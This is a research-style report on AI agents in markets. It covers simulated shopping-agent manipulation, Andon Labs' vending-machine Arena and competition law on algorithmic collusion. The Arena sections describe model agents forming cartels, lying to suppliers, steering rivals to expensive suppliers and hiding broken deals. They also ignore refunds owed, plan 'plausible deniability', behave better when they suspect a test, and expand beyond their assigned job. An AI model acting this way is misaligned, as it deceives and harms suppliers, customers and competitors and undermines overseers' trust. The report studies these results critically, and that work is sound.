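Every request that Microsoft quotes promotes the company behind it, and none disparages a competitor. Microsoft lists "competitor sabotage" among the dangers, but its example is a hypothetical assistant that repeatedly recommends one invoicing service to a freelancer, although others are equally good or better. The other services lose business, as they might to any misleading advertisement, but nobody has made a false claim about them.

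Companies with many competitors have a good reason to promote themselves rather than attack a rival, since an attack would also help the other competitors. This reason is weaker for hotels, because a guest who avoids one hotel may well choose the one next door.

The figures are counts of attempts, some of which may have failed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported. Microsoft gives no estimate of how often a planted memory changed a recommendation. It sells security software that can search for these links, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

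### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same biases

Sellers write the product text, but the platform decides which products a shopping agent sees first. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when sellers and the platform both learn to exploit the agent's biases. Position bias is an obvious target, since Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the listings 77% of the time in tests Affonso cites.

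The simulated market had one platform and six sellers, whose products differed in quality and had fixed prices. In each round, the platform chose how much the ranking depended on sellers' bids, which products received a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an option meant to make another product look better. Each seller chose how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor its description to the shopping agent. The platform and sellers used Q-learning for 20,000 rounds in each of 100 trials.

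A formula stood in for the shopping agent. It scored each product on quality and price, then added bonuses for a good position, a badge, a manipulative description and a decoy that favored it. Products with higher scores were more likely to be chosen. Affonso measured the consumer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learned | Average consumer benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
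| Nobody (honest sellers, ranking by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, consumers would have lost 17.4% (27.0 − 9.6), but they lost more than twice that. Affonso argues that this happens because the ranking decides which products get the positions that trigger the agent's biases, and manipulative text is most effective in those positions. In further tests with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' learning helped consumers when quality had at least a third of the weight and severely harmed them when the ranking depended entirely on bids.

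The "more than double" comparison is weaker than it looks because it relies on the platform-only result. As Affonso describes the payoffs, the platform earns only a share of the winning seller's bid, and in that condition all the sellers bid zero. The platform would earn nothing whatever it did, so it would have no profits to learn from. Neither the 27.0% loss nor the 17.4% derived from it can then measure learned exploitation. The 37.1% loss when everyone learned does not have this problem.

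Another problem is that the simulated agent gives little weight to quality. Without its biases, an agent following the published formula would choose the best of the six products only about 17% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. The average consumer benefit would be about 0.14, lower than when the platform and sellers both exploit the biased agent. The agent does well in the fair market mainly because the platform steers it towards the best products. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality and made all the biases equal, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. An agent that examines products more carefully should therefore be harder to exploit, though not immune.

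### Is this collusion?

Affonso calls the outcome "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and sellers operate at different levels of the market and never make an agreement. But there is a good reason to call it something else. Harrington's definition of collusion requires reward and punishment, and Affonso argues that neither is needed in this market because nobody is tempted to defect.

The sellers also don't benefit as cartel members would. Their profits fell as they spent money on bids and manipulation, much as both sellers lose in the prisoner's dilemma. They couldn't have raised prices together, because the simulation fixed every price. The link between the sellers and the platform isn't entirely tacit either, since the sellers pay the platform for better positions.

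The result looks more like an advertising race in which the platform collects the bids and buyers get worse products. Affonso is right that an authority looking only for an agreement could miss this harm. The authority would learn more by checking whether the platform's ranking still reflects quality, and how much a shopping agent's choices change when the same products are reordered.

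## What language-model agents did in a simulated vending business

Most of the experiments described so far gave agents one or two kinds of action, such as setting a price or writing a product description. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs, agents set prices, find suppliers and negotiate with them, answer complaints, and write to their competitors. In a single run, an agent can collude with a competitor, cheat it, trade with it, or try to ruin it.

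### The rules of the Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test that the Arena extends. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and moves the stock from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait and switch, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

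In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In a round from July 2026, the agents knew that their competitors were also AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Inc. Russia reports that the agents could complain to a simulated management, which accepted their complaints but never intervened.

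Press reports differ from Andon's own pages on what the agents were trying to achieve. TechCrunch's report on the July round, translated into Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes the mission as earning more money than the other models, which would reward relative performance. But Andon writes that in the Arena "all scoring is individual", and its published single-player prompt tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a blunter instruction from the February round, to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". An agent gets no credit for a competitor's losses under any of the three quoted wordings.

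The scoring rule seems to have stayed the same through 2026. In its May post, Andon describes winning as maximising the money balance over time, and in its September post it still compares agents by their average balance. The official objective is therefore each agent's own profit, or λ = 0. But Andon also counts who wins each game, and a model that recognises a benchmark may try to rank higher without being told to. The results can't show whether agents were pursuing profit or rank.

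As in the duopoly example, an agent that cares only about its own balance can still have reason to collude, and to sabotage.

### February to May: a cartel, a clean winner and a poor manager

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena in February 2026. According to Claude World, it persuaded GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to join it in charging $3.00 for water and $2.50 for standard products. It wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" when they agreed.

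Opus 4.6 also worked against the same competitors. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it deliberately sent them to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several months later in the simulation. It also sold KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Futurism gives no figure for what the bad advice cost the competitors.

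Opus 4.6 also lied to its suppliers. It promised one supplier that it would order more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it was also buying elsewhere, and got a 40% price cut. Inc. describes a negotiation in which the model claimed to have quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips and $0.70 to $1.00 for cans, which Andon says it made up.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as Opus 4.6 had. Altman has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Andon reported in its September post that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

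Opus 4.8, which Andon tested in May, colluded less often than the earlier Claude models. Andon found none of their lying to suppliers or attempts to control competitors. It also earned less, and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. It would be easy to conclude that good behaviour cost it money, but Andon Labs describes failures that have little to do with ethics:

- Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership".
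- It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

Reluctance to lie might partly explain weak negotiation, but it doesn't explain leaving the machine empty. The Coke, like the fly book, was overpriced without a cartel. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". Andon hypothesizes that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its records more than twice as often.

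When Opus 4.8 did collude, it identified its conduct as collusion. In one run it considered whether it could be reported for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later wrote that it had "confirmed the collusion with both parties". It also threatened a competitor that had cut its prices, writing that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would "bleed out first" in a price war. The threat resembles the punishment in Harrington's definition of collusion more closely than most findings from the controlled pricing experiments do, although threatening a price war costs a seller less than fighting one.

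### June: one model starts every cartel

In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon's "never accepts" claim about GPT-5.5 is hard to reconcile with its May post. That post reports an Arena contest between Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and quotes Opus 4.8 as having confirmed a deal with "both parties". If the quotation comes from that contest, GPT-5.5 was one of the parties. But the quotation may come from another run, Opus 4.8 may have misread a reply, or GPT-5.5 may have behaved differently in May and June. The claim is therefore safest read as a description of five games.

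Fable 5 started cartels but finished behind both competitors. When customers pick the cheapest machine, a cartel most benefits a seller that stays outside it and charges slightly less. GPT-5.5 was in that position whenever the two Claude models agreed on a price. Its good results may be due to its competitors' cartels as well as its own skill, and they don't prove that a market rewards honesty.

In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon says the difference in email volume doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of emails that involved coordination was also more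 than twice as high for Fable 5.

Fable 5's private reasoning is unusually explicit. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, after penny-by-penny undercutting had hurt both it and a competitor called Owen, it considered offering Owen a deal that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability". In another case, according to NeuronFeed, it refused a cartel invitation by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a court that read only the emails would have seen only the refusal.

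Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, creating "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate the competitor's prices. Selling stock to a competitor is ordinary trade and can help both sides, but Fable 5 also wanted to be able to withhold stock if the competitor charged too little.

Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does, though the company calls this idea speculative. Alternatively, training examples may discourage fraud more consistently than price-fixing. One refusal isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

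### July: the $2.15 agreement

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played six Arena games in the July round. In the best-known episode, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit in a couple of days. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

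Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. According to Сизов, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to management because Sol's conduct was competitive rather than fraudulent. The next day, Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement that Sol had broken first.

To see why one cent was enough, suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest seller, and split evenly between sellers when prices are equal.

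| | Sol's profit per day |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the day it cheats. If the others only match its price, it then loses 10 cents a day and stays ahead for 127 days. If they start a price war that takes the price down to cost, it loses the gain in two days. Opus 5's response on water was mild, so it would have done little to discourage another cut. A delay in the others' response makes cheating even more attractive, and the agents' inboxes refresh only at night.

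Sol started with this betrayal, but Opus 5 later broke far more agreements, 11 by Andon's count, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 tried to divide the market by product category and agreed on minimum prices while planning to undercut them on its most profitable items. TechFeed reports that after Opus 5 broke one deal with Kimi K3, it hid this from Kimi for a week while both of Kimi's competitors undercut Kimi's prices.

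The count of 11 would be more informative alongside the number of agreements each model made, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Timing also matters, because broken agreements would be less surprising late in the year than early on. Unsold stock counts for nothing at the end of the year, so every agent has a reason to cut prices in the final days, whatever it has promised. A known last day also weakens cartels in theory, since nobody can punish cheating after it. If all the sellers expect cheating on the last day, they have no reason to keep to the agreement the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

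Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being asked. It offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had considered a similar plan in June. Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. It invented lower quotes to push suppliers' prices down. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored complaints from some who were owed refunds.

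Opus 5's record $11,182 is its average score in the single-player test, but several reports attach it to this competitive round. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives it as the result of a year of "competitive" operation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the highest balance among the three competitors, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 won it by repeatedly lying and breaking deals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* confirms that the headline score is an average of five runs in which an agent operates alone. Lying to suppliers may have contributed to Opus 5's score, but breaking cartel agreements cannot have, because the single-player test has no competitors.

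### September: no cartels, but more lies

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games between three newer models, none of which colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Only two months earlier, Opus 5 had joined cartels in every game. Opus 5.5 also faced different competitors, so it may have received fewer invitations to collude, but its roughly thirty refusals suggest that it still had many chances.

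GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. All three agents earned less in the Arena than in the single-player test.

| Agent | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition would explain the fall, though the two versions may also differ in how many customers pass the machines. These balances are hard to compare with those from rounds with cartels, because different models played in each round and a skilled buyer can earn more than a cartel member that overpays for its stock.

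All three models deceived their suppliers. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the correct figure in its text when it made the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00, but the new supplier matched the false figure.

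GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to competitors as well, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest single-player balance, $15,515, so a model can do well on this test without giving false quotes.

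### Collusion, betrayal, sabotage or hard bargaining

The press coverage tends to put all these acts together as cheating, but they affect competitors and buyers very differently.

| Act | Agent | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on minimum prices or dividing up products | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Collusion |
| Threatening a price war unless a competitor restores its price | Opus 4.8 | Enforcing collusion |
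| Offering wholesale discounts to competitors that follow its retail prices | Opus 5 | Collusion, with supply as the reward |
| Selling at $2.14 after agreeing on $2.15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Betrayal |
| Hiding a broken deal for a week | Opus 5 | Betrayal |
| Sending competitors to expensive suppliers | Opus 4.6 | Sabotage |
| Asking management to disqualify a competitor for matching a price cut | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempted sabotage |
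| Selling snacks at a markup to a competitor short of stock | Opus 4.6 | Hard bargaining |
| Inventing quotes from other suppliers | Opus 4.6, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and others | Deceptive bargaining |

Breaking the price agreement hurts the other sellers and helps buyers, like any cheating on a cartel, and it passes the earlier test for ordinary competition. The promise itself is harder to defend if Sol never intended to keep to $2.15, because it was then a way to get competitors to overprice, much like showing a decoy price to a competitor's bot. If they had been charging $2.15 anyway, Sol could have undercut them without a promise.

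Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier fails the same test, because Opus 4.6 gains only if the competitor then raises its prices or stocks less. A misleading email takes almost no effort to send, so even a small expected gain could make it worthwhile.

Sol's complaint is harder to classify. Opus 5 had in fact charged less than $2.15, and an honest seller may also report a competitor. But the rule Opus 5 broke was a cartel's price floor, Sol had broken it first, and disqualifying Opus 5 would have removed it from the market without improving anything Sol sold.

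False quotes harm the supplier rather than a competing machine, but they can still affect competition because an agent that lies to get cheaper stock can undercut an honest one. Ignored refund requests fit none of these headings, since it is the customer who loses money.

The Arena offers much more evidence of collusion than of sabotage. Agents formed cartels in several rounds and with several models, but there were only a few clear cases of sabotage. This fits how the agents are scored, since a cartel raises every member's balance, while an agent that harms one of several competitors also helps the others. It may also reflect the available tools, since an agent can propose a price in one email but can't corrupt a competitor's data or break its machine.

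### How far the results can be trusted

Andon ran only five Arena games in June, six in July and four in September, and individual runs vary a great deal. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model in the original single-player test had runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In an Arena game, one agent's breakdown also changes the market for the others. Because the three agents in a game influence one another throughout the year, six games are closer to six observations than to eighteen.

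The simulation also makes collusion easy. Agents have email and are allowed to collaborate, and in the July round management acted on none of the complaints. An owner who told a human manager to do whatever it takes, then ignored every complaint, might also end up with a cartel. But the instructions didn't ask for price-fixing, and the setting doesn't fully determine the conduct, because agents behaved differently under similar conditions. Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down collusion, while Fable 5 sought it out.

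The agents often knew or suspected that the business wasn't real. After the February round, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, said that models now have "a pretty good grasp on what's going on", according to Futurism. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If agents misbehave because they believe nobody will be hurt, the Arena results overstate how much they would misbehave in a real shop.

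Awareness of the simulation can also make agents behave better. Opus 4.8 once rejected a price deal as "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times it speculated about what penalties the designers might have built in. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more". An agent that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave worse once it believes nobody is watching. Simulation awareness therefore makes the results less certain, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate how badly agents would behave outside a simulation.

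Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test is better for individual observations than for reliable comparisons between models. He argues that the results still matter because people can usually tell a game from real life, and nobody has established that current models can. This is a fair reason for caution, since an agent that mistakes a real business for a test could apply the same excuses to real customers, though we can't tell from this how often that would happen.

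Andon also selects the quotations. If Arena runs are as long as single-player ones, six games with three agents produce between 54,000 and 108,000 messages, enough to find something alarming from almost any model. Counts, such as 11 broken agreements or 30 refusals, are more useful than quotations, though they still depend on how Andon defines an agreement or a refusal. Outsiders have had little chance to check Andon's results. In May 2026, elizaOS, a project that rebuilt the original test from the published paper, noted that Andon had not released runnable code for the official version.

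According to TechFeed, however, Anthropic reported that in its own tests Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because a model may rarely deceive people in ordinary audits but do so often in a year-long contest for money, where it has far more opportunities and something to gain.

Real businesses would provide a better test of whether awareness matters. In an earlier trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude ran a real vending kiosk. It bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and lost its money, but it had no competitor to collude with or attack. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models now start real businesses and compete for the most profit. The businesses on its front page have each made between zero and four sales and lost money, so they have had little market power to abuse.

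## Which conduct is illegal, and what reduces it

Competition law prohibits certain ways of reaching high prices, most of which involve contact between competitors, but it mostly doesn't restrict how high prices can be. GPT-5.6 Sol sent an email proposing that nobody sell below $2.15. If human managers had sent it and their competitors had accepted, they would have formed an illegal cartel. Two Q-learning programs that settle on a price of 1.78 hurt buyers in much the same way, but their owners have probably broken no law.

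### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Telling a competitor next month's prices can count as a concerted practice. All of these laws allow a firm to read its rivals' public prices and respond to them, even if every firm does so and prices stay high.

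The first four rows below are the kinds of algorithmic collusion in the CMA's March 2026 post, which takes them from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. The last row is an attack that Rocher and colleagues devised and warn may fall outside both EU and US competition law. The attacker acts alone, so there is no agreement.

| Conduct | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal | The Amazon poster sellers | Clearly illegal |
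| Sellers share confidential data through one pricing program | The allegations against RealPage, below | Can be illegal, but US courts disagree about the details |
| Each seller's own program follows or punishes rivals in a predictable way | Amazon's "resetting" sellers | Usually legal without an agreement or concerted practice |
| Learning agents reach high prices without communicating | Calvano's Q-learning programs | Probably legal |
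| One seller steers a rival's program to a high price | Rocher's attacker | Possibly outside the law |

In the UK, the CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Such an investigation can change how firms behave in future, but it doesn't lead to fines for past conduct. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) points out, the CMA wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether authorities could object to autonomous tacit collusion. The CMA claimed no new power to do so in its 2026 post.

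If companies in the UK agree to collude, each can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals risk disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction. The CMA pays informants up to £250,000, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

### RealPage and other shared pricing software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of these programs relied on competing landlords' confidential records, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Unlike publicly advertised rents, these records show what tenants actually pay and how many apartments a competitor expects to have empty. The department also alleged that rules in the software pushed rents up, and that competing landlords discussed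 pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. A federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*.

- When the software calculates a rent, it can use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease.
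- Existing models trained on such data can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future ones can't distinguish areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent cuts must apply equally to rent increases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

The age limit is meant to let programs learn from past leases without helping landlords coordinate rents. A program can still use a year-old lease to estimate how tenants respond to higher rents, but the lease reveals little about what a competing landlord will charge next week.

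RealPage settled with the Justice Department without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing (Nelson, *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*). North Carolina is still pursuing its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In July 2026 the Justice Department also filed a proposed judgment against one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, which its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains.

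Renters sued separately, and on October 15, 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords, who deny wrongdoing. Legal fees and other approved deductions take about 38% of that money. The payments are based on estimates that the software raised rents by 2% to 13%, depending on the city, but no court has tested those estimates. Claims continue against RealPage and the remaining landlords, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, although *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled. Another settlement may follow, since the judge said in October that he would consider objections from state attorneys general to a possible deal (Beck, 2026, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

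These settlements leave the main legal question open, and two appeals courts have reached different results on it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software and remained free to set their own prices. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same supplier, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) explains. The guests who brought that case still have to prove it.

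In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026), Goerlich, Powell and colleagues see a potential conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit considered only each hotel's separate contract with a common supplier. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim of a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through such a supplier.

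Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a case can proceed if plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the software supplier confidential data and that the software pooled it to recommend prices. Courts tend to dismiss claims that don't involve such pooling. The line isn't perfectly clear, because in 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a case against another hotel software company, Amadeus, despite allegations that it shared aggregated, anonymous information.

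Courts also disagree about how to judge such an arrangement. Price-fixing between competitors is normally illegal "per se", so a defendant can't argue that it did no harm. One court applied that rule in a 2024 case over Yardi's rental software, but the court in the renters' case against RealPage applied the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiffs must show that the arrangement harmed competition.

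The legal distinction that Holland & Knight describes would give buyers little protection against most of the agents in the experiments. Keppo's DeepSeek sellers and Calvano's programs used public prices and their own results, and no supplier pooled data for them.

### California and other states

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, restricts "common pricing algorithms." According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the term covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide, for example, whether a supplier coerces customers by making its recommendations tedious to reject.

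The first prohibition adds little, because conspiring to fix prices was already illegal. A change to court procedure may matter more. People who sue under California's main competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms, which is hard to do before seeing the firms' internal documents. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater.

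California's law doesn't affect a firm's own pricing tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Language-model agents may be harder to classify. The law's definition of a common pricing algorithm doesn't require competitor data to be confidential, so two shops that ask the same chatbot to set prices from each other's public listings might be using one. They would break the law only if they also conspired or coerced someone.

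New York's and Connecticut's laws go further than California's because they don't require proof that landlords agreed with one another, but they restrict only rent-setting software. New York prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Connecticut's ban, in force since January 2026, covers programs that use competitors' nonpublic data to advise on rents or vacancies.

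### Which rules reach sabotage

No single law covers sabotage. The table takes one act against each kind of target and gives the US rule that fits it best.

| Act | Target | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending competitors to expensive suppliers, as Opus 4.6 did | Costs | Fraud or interference with business | Showing that a lie caused the loss |
| Selling at cost until a rival closes | Survival | Monopolisation | Proving prices below cost and likely recoupment |
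| Placing large orders in order to cancel them | Data | Market manipulation | Proving intent |
| Posting a false review of the hotel next door | Reputation | False advertising, and a 2024 FTC rule against fake reviews | Finding out who wrote it |
| Hiding an instruction to a shopping agent in a product page | The buyer's software | Possibly computer misuse | The seller has edited only its own page |
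| Making a bogus complaint to the platform | Access to the market | Interference with business | Distinguishing it from an honest complaint |
| Mapping a rival's program and steering it | The pricing algorithm | Probably none | Each step is an ordinary price change |

The US test for predatory pricing is strict. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a victim must show that the predator priced below an appropriate measure of its own costs and was likely to recoup the losses. In the earlier price war, firm A made 90 units and sold them at 30, the cost of making each extra unit. A lost money only because of its fixed costs, which raised its average total cost to about 35.6. US courts often compare the price with variable cost, so A would probably win a predation case.

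EU law is stricter if A is dominant in its market. Under the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, a price between average variable cost and average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor, and the victim doesn't have to prove that A could recoup its losses. A language-model agent may write such a plan down. Opus 4.8's email telling a competitor that it would "bleed out first", for example, would be useful evidence of one in a European court.

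Spoofing raises a similar problem of intent. US law explicitly bans it in futures markets, where a prosecutor must show that the trader placed an order intending to cancel it. The trading agent in Byrd's simulation learned to spoof from profits alone, and a court could not easily find intent in a table of numbers. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, the test is whether an order is likely to give a false or misleading signal. This suits software better, because an authority can judge the order without having to infer intent from the program.

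### Who answers for an agent nobody told to collude

If two agents reach high prices without any contact, usually no one has broken the law. Liability is harder to determine when an agent forms a cartel by email without its owner's knowledge.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within weeks, one agent had posted an invitation to form cartels, which drew hundreds of comments. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that owners and developers could be liable for failing to put safeguards in place when agents communicate like this. Such liability would be new, but it fits existing European case law on firms that receive sensitive information from competitors.

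In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. An agency could be liable if it knew about the cap and hadn't publicly distanced itself. Applying this rule to AI agents gives owners a reason not to read their agents' email, because an owner who finds a cartel proposal there has to object, while one who never looks can claim not to have known.

A second European judgment from 2016, *VM Remonts*, weakens that excuse. It concerned a company whose outside consultant had coordinated its bid with competitors' bids. The company could be liable if it controlled the consultant, if it knew about the plan and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the coordination and accepted the risk. After the Arena results, an owner who gives an agent its competitors' addresses and tells it to do "whatever it takes" would find it hard to argue that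 a cartel was unforeseeable. If courts instead treated agents like employees, the owner would generally be liable even without knowing about the cartel.

Companies that supply pricing software or advice can also be liable. RealPage was the main defendant in the Justice Department's case, and AB 325 covers people who distribute a common pricing algorithm. The CMA warns pricing consultants that they can break the law by giving rivals advice based on each other's confidential data. A developer's duties are less clear when competitors happen to use the same general-purpose model, since the developer may not know that the model is setting prices.

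Criminal cases are harder to bring, because prosecutors generally need a person who knowingly joined the conspiracy. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, recently said that competitors could meet this condition by knowingly agreeing to use software that sets prices using their nonpublic data. His reasoning wouldn't cover an owner who only asked an agent to make a profit.

### Steering buyers to the cheaper seller

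Most tacit collusion is legal, so researchers have looked for ways to make it unprofitable. A platform decides which sellers buyers see, and it can use this control to send more customers to sellers that cut prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that do this, both in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers.

The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest offers. A seller that undercuts the cartel then wins every customer, but the price war that follows also hurts sellers more, because competition now pushes profits to zero. In the two-seller logit market, the discount factor needed to sustain a cartel therefore rises only from about 0.39 to 0.50. Buyers also can't choose a product they prefer if it costs more.

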